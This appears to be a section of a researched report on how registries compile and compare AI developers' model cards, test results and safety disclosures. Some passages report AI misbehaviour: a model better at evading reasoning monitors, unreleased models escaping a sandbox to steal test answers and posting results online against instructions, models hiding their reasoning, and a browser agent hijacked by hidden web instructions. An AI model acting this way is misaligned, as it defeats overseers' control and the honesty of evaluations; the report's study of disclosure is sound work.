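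xAI's score shows why a human check would be worthwhile. Campsie and colleagues, who made the Free Systems trading cards, wrote in September 2026 that Grok 4.6 was the first of xAI's Grok models with any kind of extensive model card. Yet xAI was already among the top scorers in the Atlas nine months earlier. Both claims could be correct, because the Atlas also counts information outside model cards and "extensive" is a matter of opinion. But it is also possible that the language models were too generous with the label "Detailed". Two people could settle this by labelling a few hundred fields by hand, which would cost more than $3 but not very much more than a week of work.

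### How Evaluation Cards joins its sources

Evaluation Cards, by Reuel and colleagues, combines about 100,000 test results from data that other projects had already structured. It requires less interpretation of text than the Atlas, but matching model names is harder. One source may list a model as "gpt-4", another as "gpt-4-0613" and a third as "OpenAI GPT-4". Without a common identifier, the software would treat these as three models and split the results among them. But "gpt-4-0613" refers to one dated version, so treating it as identical to every "gpt-4" could mix results from different versions.

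Reuel and colleagues deal with this by keeping a running list of aliases and mapping each to a stable identifier. They do the same for benchmarks, so they can give each score a path that distinguishes, for example, MATH-500 from other versions of MATH. The software can then attach the benchmark's description and what is known about the model to the score.

The third component is a list of what a good report should include. Reuel and colleagues started with 748 papers, kept the 52 that proposed evaluation practices or reporting standards, and organised the recommendations by stage, from designing a test to publishing the result. They also interviewed 12 people who build, run or rely on evaluations. The final set of fields leaves out recommendations that published documents rarely mention, such as doing a pilot run. This avoids blanks that no compiler could fill, but a test with a complete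 record might still have been badly prepared.

The software compares each record with these fields and produces four warning signals:

- **Reproducibility** depends on whether the report includes the settings needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template, the maximum length of the answer and the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. At least one essential setting was missing for 96.5% of results.
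- **Completeness** is the share of documentation fields that have an entry. The median benchmark had 10.7%.
- **Provenance** identifies whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and adds known risks of the benchmark.
- **Comparability** covers differences in set-up and differences in scores for what should be the same test. Where more than one organisation had reported, the scores differed by more than the coalition's 5% threshold in 51.9% of groups.

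The comparability figure is the most worrying of these for anyone who builds a table of scores, because it suggests that the choice of source could often affect a ranking. But it covers only a small part of the corpus, because nearly every result has only one source. Developers also disclosed less about their settings than outsiders did. Where both had reported, outsiders filled in 16.6% of the reproducibility fields and developers filled in none.

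These signals are warnings about the evidence, not judgments of the model. A score may be accurate even if its temperature setting was not published, and publishing every setting does not rule out a flawed test. Errors can also come from the sources. Reuel and colleagues display the machine-drafted benchmark descriptions exactly as they receive them, so any mistake missed by the supplying project's factual consistency checks will also appear in Evaluation Cards.

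### A score without its conditions

Free Systems' card for Astra shows how much a missing condition can matter. It lists a score of 99.9 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goal the player must work out without instructions. The label next to the score, "Interactive reasoning · human-relative efficiency", describes what the benchmark measures but not how the testers ran it.

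*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports two main results. They differ mainly in the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote down, and it scored 62.7%. It scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its own model. These features preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and compressed long conversations so that the model could reuse earlier work.

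ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the like-for-like comparison because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface. Astra's two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, also come from different settings for how much reasoning the model does, but the harness accounts for nearly all of the gap. At the "max" setting, Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 98.6% with the other. At "high", it scored 54.8% and 99.9%.

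Both numbers are genuine. A company that plans to use Astra with OpenAI's own tools might care more about 99.9%, but someone comparing Astra with a rival needs either 62.7% or a rival's score from an equivalent set-up. The opening of OpenAI's launch announcement gives 99.9% without naming the harness, so a record copied from that paragraph would omit the harness too.

Free Systems should show the test set-up next to the score, as in "99.9 (Provider Adapter harness, high effort)". Even if the set-up is explained elsewhere, it belongs there because visitors can put two cards side by side and will compare the scores. The EvalEval Coalition asks developers to disclose the harness and its version, how the model handles context and how much reasoning it may do. These are the conditions that differ between Astra's two scores.

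### Codes for missing values

Compilers also have to decide what to enter when there is no value. An empty field for tests of child safety could mean that the developer ran no tests, that it ran some and kept the results private, or that the model only predicts the weather. At least three codes are necessary to keep these cases apart:

- **Not tested**: the developer states that it did not run the test.
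- **Not reported**: the compiler searched the documents and found nothing either way.
- **Not applicable**: the test makes no sense for this model.

The most common mistake is probably entering "not tested" when a report doesn't mention a test. That accuses the developer of skipping the test, which the developer may be able to disprove with an internal document. The compiler can defend "not reported" if the record includes the documents searched and the search date. The EvalEval Coalition similarly treats a missing field as a claim that the developer didn't make.

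The Atlas uses the single label "Absent" for all of these cases, which makes its results harder to interpret. Its 50 models include vision models, and if some of these only classify images, testing whether they deceive users in conversation would make little sense. Mamirov and colleagues describe no way to exclude irrelevant fields, so some of the 148 points lost on deception may come from models to which the test doesn't apply.

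### How missing values and weights decide a ranking

How a registry treats missing values can determine which report ranks higher. For example, a scorecard might have three fields, weighted 50, 30 and 20. Report A scores 0.6 on all three. Report B scores 0.9 on the first and 0.5 on the third, but has no value for the second. Report A ranks higher, 0.60 to 0.55, if the missing value counts as zero, but Report B ranks higher, 0.79 to 0.60, if its missing field is left out and the other two weights are rescaled.

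A's total is 0.60 under any method. If the compiler counts the missing field as zero, B's total is:

(50 × 0.9 + 30 × 0 + 20 × 0.5) ÷ 100 = 0.55

B loses. If the compiler drops the missing field and divides by the remaining weight, B's total is:

(50 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.5) ÷ 70 = 0.79

B now wins comfortably, although nothing in either report has changed.

The codes help to choose between the methods. If the field is not applicable to B, dropping it is fair. If B's developer didn't report it, a zero makes sense on a scorecard of disclosure. "Not tested" is harder to score, because a developer that admits to skipping a test might deserve credit for disclosure but none for testing.

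On a scorecard meant to rate the testing itself, neither 0.55 nor 0.79 is right when a field is unreported. The compiler can conclude only that B's total lies between 0.55 and 0.85, depending on what the developer left out. B would beat A if the missing field deserved more than about 0.17. Publishing the range would be more honest than publishing a single number.

Dropping unreported fields also rewards developers for withholding information. Suppose B's developer knows that its work in the missing area would score only 0.3. Publishing the details would give B a total of 0.64, compared with 0.79 if the developer left them out.

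Even with no missing values, the choice of what to include can change the order. *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, an article by the Turkish news channel TRT Haber, describes such a case in an Artificial Analysis index that combines several benchmarks into one score. When Astra launched in September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led it 66 to 61. Four days later, Artificial Analysis added new tests and removed one on which models already scored close to the maximum, and the lead shrank to 57 to 55. Three days after that, Artificial Analysis added tests of command-line work and office automation, where Astra was stronger, and the two models tied at 53.

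Artificial Analysis had sensible reasons for the changes, including wanting more of the index to come from private tests, which models can't have memorised. It raised their share from 20% to 45%. But anyone who compared Astra's 61 from the start of that week with another model's score from the end of it would have been comparing numbers on different scales. A record of any combined score therefore needs the index version as well as the date.

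### Completeness and safety

A completeness score measures how many questions a developer answers and in how much detail, not how reassuring the answers are. Under the Atlas's rules, a developer that explains in detail how its model failed to resist half of all jailbreak attempts can earn the full four points for that field. A developer with a much more resistant model may earn fewer points because it describes its tests in one vague sentence.

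The GPT-6.2 card contains several disclosures of this kind. OpenAI reported regressions in resistance to jailbreaks and said it had adjusted the models' refusals in response. It also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. thezvi praised the company for reporting the regressions plainly and was alarmed by the finding about monitors. A completeness score could measure only whether OpenAI disclosed these results, so disclosing them would raise the score even though they should make readers more worried.

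Mamirov and colleagues make the problem worse by calling their percentages "compliance". They started from the EU's documentation requirements, but added other sources and chose the weights themselves. A score of 80% means that three language models found public information on most of the items that Mamirov and colleagues consider important. It doesn't mean that the developer meets 80% of its legal duties, let alone that its models are 80% safe.

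## What have researchers learned by comparing developers' reports?

Software can count the tests that reports mention, but only closer reading can show whether a developer described a test well enough for others to judge it. A few groups have done this reading, mostly on small samples, and found that developers often publish results without the details readers need to interpret them.

### Tests for chemical and biological misuse

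Developers assess this risk partly with benchmarks, which are sets of questions on subjects such as laboratory methods. In *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed a checklist of what a report should disclose about each benchmark. It has 28 criteria in six categories: relevance to a threat, design and grading, elicitation (how testers tried to get the model's best performance), results, comparison with human experts or another baseline, and interpretation. At most 23 criteria can apply to any one test because some are alternatives. For example, three apply only if people grade the answers, and three others only if a model does.

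In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most benchmarks, two of them separately judged whether the report met each criterion fully, partly or not at all, and recorded their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, in a few cases by majority vote. Only one of them did the first round of scoring for the Gemini report because they were short of time. They sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising the scores. A company that withheld details for security reasons could still get credit if a third party vouched for those details.

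Together, the three reports at least partly satisfied 16 of the 23 criteria, including eight that at least one report satisfied fully. But no single test at least partly satisfied more than 11. OpenAI's best-documented test, on laboratory protocols, reached 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it. The best-documented tests from Anthropic and Google reached 11 of 23 and 5 of 19.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could improve their reports a lot just by copying one another. All three used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to find out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. Google published confidence intervals for its result but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic published expert scores but no confidence intervals.

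Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models and gave no expert scores, so readers could see that it had improved but not how good it was. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications to Google's chart. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. The virology comparison favors Gemini because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

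No report even partly met any of the other seven criteria. One of these is that the report include an example question. Anthropic, for instance, used a private set of 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge, but readers can't tell whether the answers are facts or something closer to a plan. Publishing a single question with the dangerous parts removed would help, and would do little to spoil the test for future models.

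Another unmet criterion is full disclosure of elicitation details, such as the prompts and how much computing power the model could use. Companies may fear that these details would help attackers or competitors. Reed and colleagues suggest that in such cases a company could show everything to an independent party, which would then state publicly whether the company had followed good practice.

None of the companies explained which combination of results would have changed its conclusion. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance but didn't publish them in enough detail to show this. Anthropic published thresholds for individual benchmarks but didn't explain how they would combine into a higher or lower rating.

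These reports were among the most detailed available. Reed and colleagues left out companies that had published no report on their flagship model or too little to score, so an average report from that spring would probably have scored lower. All three researchers helped write STREAM, and they accept that reasonable people could disagree with some of the criteria and scores. The problem seems to extend beyond biology. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies tend to disclose evaluations of capabilities and risks but are less open about their methods.

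Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and they called for similar studies of newer models. Nobody appears to have published STREAM scores for a 2026 report, so it's hard to say whether that impression was right. At least one of the gaps has persisted. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), a non-profit that also works on biological threats, developers don't always report a model's reasoning effort setting, and using "high" instead of "max" can change its score. An NTI working group is trying to make biological test results easier to compare.

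STREAM covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. For other risks, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) has entries that summarise what a company tested and how. One entry on cybersecurity lists 23 private hacking challenges and simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines, and gives the pages of the system card that describe them. The entries are a useful guide to the tests, though they cover fewer points about each one than STREAM does.

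### The virology scores for o1 and o3

OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test. A reader would naturally conclude that o3 was no better at this kind of problem.

OpenAI had used a multiple-choice format in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, recommends a harder format in which the model has to identify every correct answer. When SecureBio ran both models this way, o3 came out clearly ahead:

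| Format | Tested by | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one correct answer | OpenAI | 59% | 59% |
| Identify all correct answers | SecureBio | 35% | 44% |

Reed and colleagues suggest that both models may have reached the limit of what the easier format could measure, even though a score of 59% seems to leave plenty of room for improvement.

The format may not explain the whole difference. OpenAI used an early version of the test with a slightly different set of questions, and the two organisations may have set up the models differently. OpenAI couldn't have followed SecureBio's recommendation, which came out after the o3 report. It disclosed the format but didn't warn that the choice might affect the result, although it clearly explained a similar change to another benchmark, ProtocolQA.

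Copying such scores into a registry could make things worse. For example, a compiler who took o1's score from OpenAI and o3's from SecureBio would record a drop of 15 percentage points from o1 to o3, even though o3 was the better performer.

### Agents built on the models

Many people now use models through agents, products that can browse the web, edit files or make purchases with limited supervision. An agent's behaviour depends on its tools, memory and permissions as well as the model, so the model's report may leave out much of what determines how the agent behaves.

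Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025 in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They started with 95 candidates and kept general-purpose products that the public could use without programming skills. For each agent, they filled in 45 fields from public sources. Seven researchers divided the work by subject, so that the same person answered a given question for every agent, and at least one other researcher reviewed each entry. Reviewers disagreed about 37 of the 1,350 fields.

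Staufer and colleagues used separate labels for information they could not find ("None found"), confirmed absence ("None"), and fields that did not apply ("Not applicable"). This avoids the Transparency Atlas's problem of using one label for all three. They also gave developers four weeks to correct their entries. Only 23% responded, and only four offered substantive comments, so developers have not confirmed most of the blanks.

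Four of the 30 agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (Staufer and colleagues put the number at two in one of their case studies, which is probably an error.) Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents, and 23 had no information on third-party testing. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. Manus and Moonshot AI's agent each had information in one.

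Perplexity's Comet is a web browser that can carry out tasks for its user without stopping for approval. In 2025, security researchers found that instructions hidden in a web page could make it execute commands. Staufer and colleagues found that Perplexity had published research on defending against such attacks, but they found no safety evaluation of Comet itself and no sign of outside testing.

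The researchers found no information for 227 of the index's 1,350 fields, or 17%. Most of the gaps are in safety, where 135 of 240 fields (56%) were empty, compared with about 8% of all other fields. Some of these numbers have changed since the launch. In February 2026, the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* put the number of empty fields at 198 and reported that browser agents were missing the most safety information, at 64%, compared with 63% for business agents. In the paper, business agents are missing the most, at 66%, compared with 60% for browser agents. The AI Agent Index website also uses 227, so the older figure is out of date.

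Leon Staufer, the lead author, said in the University of Cambridge release that developers were much more forthcoming about what their agents could do than about safety. The benchmark figures support this, but less strongly than he suggests, because most developers published few test results of either kind. They reported capability benchmarks for only nine of the 30 agents and internal safety results for at most five.

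### Effects after release

Developers write most of a model report before the public has used the model, so the report can include little about what happens afterwards. Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya looked elsewhere for that information for the *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups. They reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports on 13 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI. They divided four broad practices into 19 more specific activities (Smith, *Report on foundation model impacts released*, 2026).

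They then judged how much progress the leading organisations and the rest had made since 2025:

| Practice | Leading organisations | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information on usage | Significant | Limited or moderate |
| Research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
| Reporting incidents and policy violations | Moderate | Limited |
| Sharing user feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

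Partnership on AI's summary page describes the other organisations' progress on usage information as both "limited" and "moderate". The labels also describe change rather than the current level of disclosure, so a company that started from almost nothing could make significant progress and still disclose very little.

Comparisons of developers' reports show what the public still can't find out. Companies now publish much more about how people use their models and which jobs the models might affect. They report child sexual abuse material that people upload or generate, but the public doesn't know how common other misuse is. Companies report environmental effects in different ways, which makes them hard to compare. They have published no research on the risk of abuse faced by the workers they rely on.

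Outside researchers can fill some of these gaps. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) examines evaluations by both developers and third parties. It finds that third parties cover bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously, while developers' reporting on bias and environmental impact has declined. But only developers can give authoritative information on matters such as the origin of their data, the labour behind content moderation and the cost of training. Interviews for the study showed that developers often give these disclosures low priority unless they help to sell the product or satisfy a regulator.

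### From one release to the next

*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) tested whether each new report from a developer keeps what the previous one said about pretraining and adds to it. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text.

Two researchers scored 41 releases from 17 model families on 24 yes/no indicators from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, covering topics such as data sources and the computing power used. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 extracted the evidence and suggested scores, then one researcher checked every score against its sources and the other reviewed them all again. The second reviewer could see the existing scores, so there is no measure of how often the two would have agreed independently.

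Ten model families had successive releases, which gave 24 pairs to compare. The later release scored lower in 11 pairs, higher in six and the same in seven. Across all pairs, the later releases lost 38 individual indicators and gained 28. Three successive DeepSeek releases scored 6, and the next three scored 5, 4 and 3.

This is weak evidence of a general decline. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 11 to six would happen by chance about a third of the time. Islam and Zaman also chose the releases by hand, and some are side branches of a family rather than direct successors. Their results do show that developers often stop disclosing information of a kind they previously disclosed.

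Total scores can hide this. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two models with unusually open documentation, both scored 17, but the later release gained three indicators and lost three others. Meta's Llama models show a similar pattern:

| | Llama 1 | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total (out of 24) | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| How Meta acquired the data (out of 7) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| How Meta processed the data (out of 3) | 3 | 0 | 3 |

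By Llama 3.1, Meta had partly reversed the decline in the totals and in disclosure about processing, but its disclosure about where the data came from kept getting worse. Meta never restored the breakdown by named source that it had given for the first Llama.

Some of the losses may be easy to fix. Islam and Zaman gave a release credit for information in an earlier report only if the developer stated that it still applied. A developer that reused the same dataset without saying so would lose points, even if the earlier report was still online. It could avoid this by adding one sentence confirming that nothing had changed.

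The study covers only models whose weights are available to download, which excludes GPT, Claude and Gemini. It also doesn't cover safety tests, and a developer could disclose less about its training data while describing its biological tests more thoroughly.

### Do the results support the safety claims?

Developers have to explain why their test results justify their conclusions, even if they document the tests perfectly. In 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly failed to do this. The companies said their tests showed that their models weren't too dangerous. But the scores often looked high, especially in biology, and the companies rarely explained why readers should find them reassuring.

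OpenAI, for example, said its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. It reported four biology tests for o3. The model did so well on the first that OpenAI said the test was approaching saturation, the point at which scores are too high to distinguish better models. o3 matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI didn't explain why these results put o3 just below the threshold rather than just above it, or what result would have changed its conclusion.

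Stein-Perlman had similar complaints about the other two. Google DeepMind said Gemini 2.5 Pro could not yet reliably guide someone through the key stages of making a weapon. It mentioned open-ended testing but shared results only from six multiple-choice tests. Anthropic accepted that Claude Opus 4 might be dangerous but said the less capable Sonnet 4 was not. It gave thresholds for many of its tests without explaining what most of them meant or which ones had determined its conclusions.

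He was less critical of some claims about cybersecurity. Google DeepMind's models scored low enough to suggest that they lacked dangerous abilities in that area, although the company hadn't published its thresholds. OpenAI's case was weaker. It argued that its models didn't do well enough on professional-level hacking challenges to be dangerous, but its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI didn't say what score would be too high.

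Stein-Perlman had no formal scoring method and described some of his examples as cherry-picked. However, Reed and colleagues used a detailed checklist to review the same generation of reports and also found that no company had clearly stated what would change its conclusion, which makes his main criticism hard to dismiss. But he did not show that any of the models was dangerous. A company can reach the right conclusion and explain it badly, or withhold evidence because publishing it would be unsafe.

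Within a few months, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were all saying that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. Stein-Perlman noted that a company can argue that a model is safe by showing either that it lacks dangerous capabilities or that it is safe despite having them. The companies were now making the second argument, which depended on safeguards to stop people from misusing the models or stealing the weights.

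Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI and especially Anthropic had given a reasonable account of how they blocked misuse, with decent evidence that their methods worked. Google DeepMind had published almost nothing on the subject, and xAI said it used filters without explaining how good they were. He generally found claims about preventing theft harder to accept. xAI said that no "motivated non-state actor" could steal its critical model information, which he found very implausible. Anthropic claimed protection against organised criminals, but its standard excluded insiders who had or could request access to the systems that process the model weights.

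This change makes it less useful to compare capability tests alone. If a developer already accepts that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, the quality of its safeguards matters more than whether its report includes an example question. But the tools for comparing safeguards are less developed. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* warns that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare them across models, and makes seven recommendations to address this. The paper comes from GovAI, an AI governance research centre where Reed and Righetti also work.

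### What comparison can establish

Reed and colleagues could tell from the three 2025 reports that every company had used a version of the virology test, that OpenAI had used the easier format, and that Google had omitted the experts' scores. With later reports, they could also check whether each company kept the same method. But they couldn't tell from the reports that o3 had improved on o1, so they needed SecureBio to test both models again.

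Comparing reports can reveal a discrepancy without explaining it. Stein-Perlman noticed that Anthropic had reported a score of 0.21 for an earlier Claude model, Sonnet 3.6, on part of a benchmark of AI research tasks, while METR had previously got 0.51 from the same model on the same part. Anthropic might have done a poor job of getting the model to perform, or the two might have calculated their scores differently. Anthropic said the scores weren't directly comparable because of differences in infrastructure, but readers can't check this.

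New tests can reveal much more than comparing reports can. Meta once reported low scores on a set of cybersecurity tests and concluded that language models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence. Other researchers repeated the tests but let the model reason step by step and use tools, and the score on one of them rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman didn't think the model was dangerous, but Meta's tests had given no good reason to believe it wasn't. Someone comparing reports might have noticed that Meta's model had no tools, but not how much difference they would make.

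Reuel and colleagues found that most published scores are never retested, but SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model outscored every human expert on each of SecureBio's knowledge benchmarks. It scored 68% on World-Class Bio, which asks about niche topics that only a few specialists know. These results are much better evidence of the model's knowledge than a developer's own summary would be, because SecureBio ran the tests itself.

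Outperforming experts on a biology test still doesn't show how much harm the model could do. AI systems have been overtaking experts on such tests for some time. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that models were mostly below expert level in early 2023, but that most of the public multiple-choice benchmarks quickly became saturated. A model that answers questions correctly also may not be able to help a novice succeed in a laboratory. SecureBio's experts questioned the model by hand as well, but they used a "railfree" variant, apparently one without the usual restrictions. They could learn what the model was willing and able to explain, but not whether the safeguards on the public version would stop someone from getting the same answers.

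## Which models and facts are missing from the registries?

Reed and colleagues could score only companies that had published a report containing something to score. Every registry has a similar limit. Developers keep some models internal, release others with a late report or no report, and leave facts out of the reports they do publish. Compilers then decide which reports to include. The missing models and facts are unlikely to be a random sample, so selection bias may push a percentage calculated from a registry consistently too high or too low.

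### Models that stay inside the company

Most registries start from public releases and have no row for a model that only the developer's staff use. Such a model can still affect outsiders. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. In one, a more capable unreleased model and versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into a Hugging Face database that held answers to the test they were taking. In the other, an unreleased model ignored instructions to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub.

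The public never had access to any of these models. The version of GPT-5.6 Sol that customers use has safeguards, so a record of it would not describe the version that took part in the break-in.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) found no standard procedure for reporting on models in internal use. It defines these models by what they do, such as writing research code, generating training data or maintaining the company's infrastructure, whether or not outsiders can also use them. A model with a public system card can therefore still have an important undocumented use. The card might describe how the model answers customers but say little about how much of the company's code the model writes or how often a person checks that code.

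California's law SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks developers to describe how they have used a model, including to build other models. But Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies what developers should disclose or make public.

They propose a list of disclosures and give priority to four:

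- which worrying behaviours the developer monitors, and what it plans to do if it sees them
- how the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models
- which safeguards apply to the internal models
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how

Developers could add this to their system cards, but Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. Developers publish system cards only when they release a model, but internal use continues between releases. A registry would need a different kind of record for these reports, with one row per company per quarter.

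A developer can also publish a system card for a model that it doesn't release to the public. *Claude Mythos*, by thezvi, discusses the card for a model that Anthropic at first gave only to cybersecurity firms, because the model could find exploitable flaws in every major operating system and browser. But Anthropic had announced that model, and outside firms were using it. A company has much less reason to document a model that outsiders don't know about.

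It's hard to say how many internal models are missing from the registries. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* summarises an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI were struggling to control internal systems more powerful than their available ones. The sources described models that hid how they reached their answers. These claims are serious, but a compiler can't do much with them because they come without a document, a test or a model name. METR got further because, according to Charnock and colleagues, four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let it examine the strongest models they use internally. It covered all four in one risk report, which leaves out every other developer.

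### Releases with a late report, or none

In three well-known cases from 2025, a developer released a model before publishing its report or without one. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March and published a model card about three weeks later. It had earlier told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that a card would come when the model was generally available. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card, and a spokesperson told TechCrunch that it wouldn't get one because it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July and dated its model card 20 August, six weeks later. It does not appear to have explained the delay publicly.

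Google's and OpenAI's reasons both depend on labels that the companies apply themselves. OpenAI had a point, since GPT-4.1 was not its most capable model and less capable models often pose less risk. But customers could build products on GPT-4.1 from the first day, and people were already using the "experimental" Gemini. If a developer decides which models are important enough to document, outsiders will have little evidence with which to challenge its decision to leave out the others.

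Meta has been late too. LeiTech, a Chinese technology outlet, reports that the company rushed out a 60-page safety assessment of one of its models a month after the model's release.

Once a late report is published, readers can easily miss that it was late. Someone who opens an archive today will find cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 and may assume that both were published at the same time as the models. The delay matters most for open-weight models, because people who have already downloaded the weights can keep using them whatever the report contains.

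### Chinese developers

In a much larger count, SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, listed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found a published safety result for the specific model in only 31 cases, or 3.6%, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun.

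Only nine of the 31 had results at or before launch, and the other 22 had them only after launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The remaining 13 presumably came with general safety statements but no results.

Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) gives more detail on the method. SemiAnalysis collected 741 product models and 116 research models, and recorded when each one appeared, under what licence, and whether its weights were available. It then searched model cards, release notes and technical reports for safety results. It counted a number or a substantive conclusion about harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities as a result, but not a mere statement that a model had gone through safety training.

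SemiAnalysis also didn't count a result for a main model toward its other sizes and versions. If a company released a model in eight sizes and published results only for the largest, it would get credit for one release out of eight. This is defensible, since a small model may not refuse harmful requests as reliably as a large one. But it makes a company with many variants look worse than one with a single model, and companies differ in how they name their variants. SemiAnalysis warned readers not to turn the companies' percentages into a safety ranking.

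The headline figure of 3.6% also goes back to 2021, when few developers anywhere published safety results, so a figure for 2026 alone would better reflect current practice. There is no comparable figure for American developers, so 3.6% alone is not enough to show that Chinese developers disclose less, though they may well do so. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found major gaps in risk-assessment disclosure at the Chinese developers Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, and at the American developers xAI and Meta.

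SemiAnalysis reported that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. This finding is more telling because it concerns the most capable models and doesn't depend on how anyone counts small variants. Chinese law may partly explain it, since the binding rules mostly govern applications and their effects on users, and don't require frontier developers to publish risk assessments based on what a model can do.

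The companies may still run tests. DeepSeek says it carries out safety assessments and red-team tests throughout development, according to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, also tests Chinese models. In July 2025, it released evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai), rating two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". But most of the results CAICT reports are anonymised, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so a compiler can't attach them to a model's record.

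These gaps affect people outside China. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that developers around the world use Alibaba's Qwen models. Someone choosing between Qwen and Claude for a product could find hundreds of pages about Claude's dangerous capabilities but very little about Qwen's. They might conclude that Claude is more dangerous, when they only have more evidence about it.

### What developers leave out of their reports

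Even when a model has a card, the card may contain little about safety. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 had a card of some kind, and 376 (75.2% of the 500) had what the paper calls safety-specific fields.

That is far from the 3.6% that SemiAnalysis found. The two studies cover different models, and popular ones probably have better cards, but most of the difference likely comes from what each study counted. Chae and colleagues searched the cards for keywords based on a list of risks from the US standards agency NIST. Information security came up in 288 cards, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear topics in 256. A keyword search counts cards that merely tell users not to make weapons as well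 as cards that report detailed biological tests.

Chae and colleagues say that many of the cards fall into the weaker group. Safety sections often contain broad disclaimers, such as that a model may generate harmful content, but no details of how anyone tested it or when its safeguards fail. If a registry filled a "safety information" field by keyword, three quarters of these models would get a "yes", and readers would learn almost nothing about how safe they are.

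Cards from Meta and Google had more safety keywords, while Qwen cards tended to have few. Download numbers explained less than 1% of the variation in how much the cards covered, so people who run a registry can't assume that the most widely used models are the best documented. The main laws don't fill the gap either, because the EU and California rules on safety disclosure mostly apply to models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations respectively, and many popular open-weight models are trained with far fewer.

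Developers of open-weight models also rarely describe how other models shaped theirs, such as through training on text that another model generated or training to imitate another model's answers. Chae and colleagues call this a hidden heritage problem, because users can't tell whether a model's refusal behavior came from its own developer or from somewhere else. If the original model has no published safety results, someone who documents a model derived from it can't include them either.

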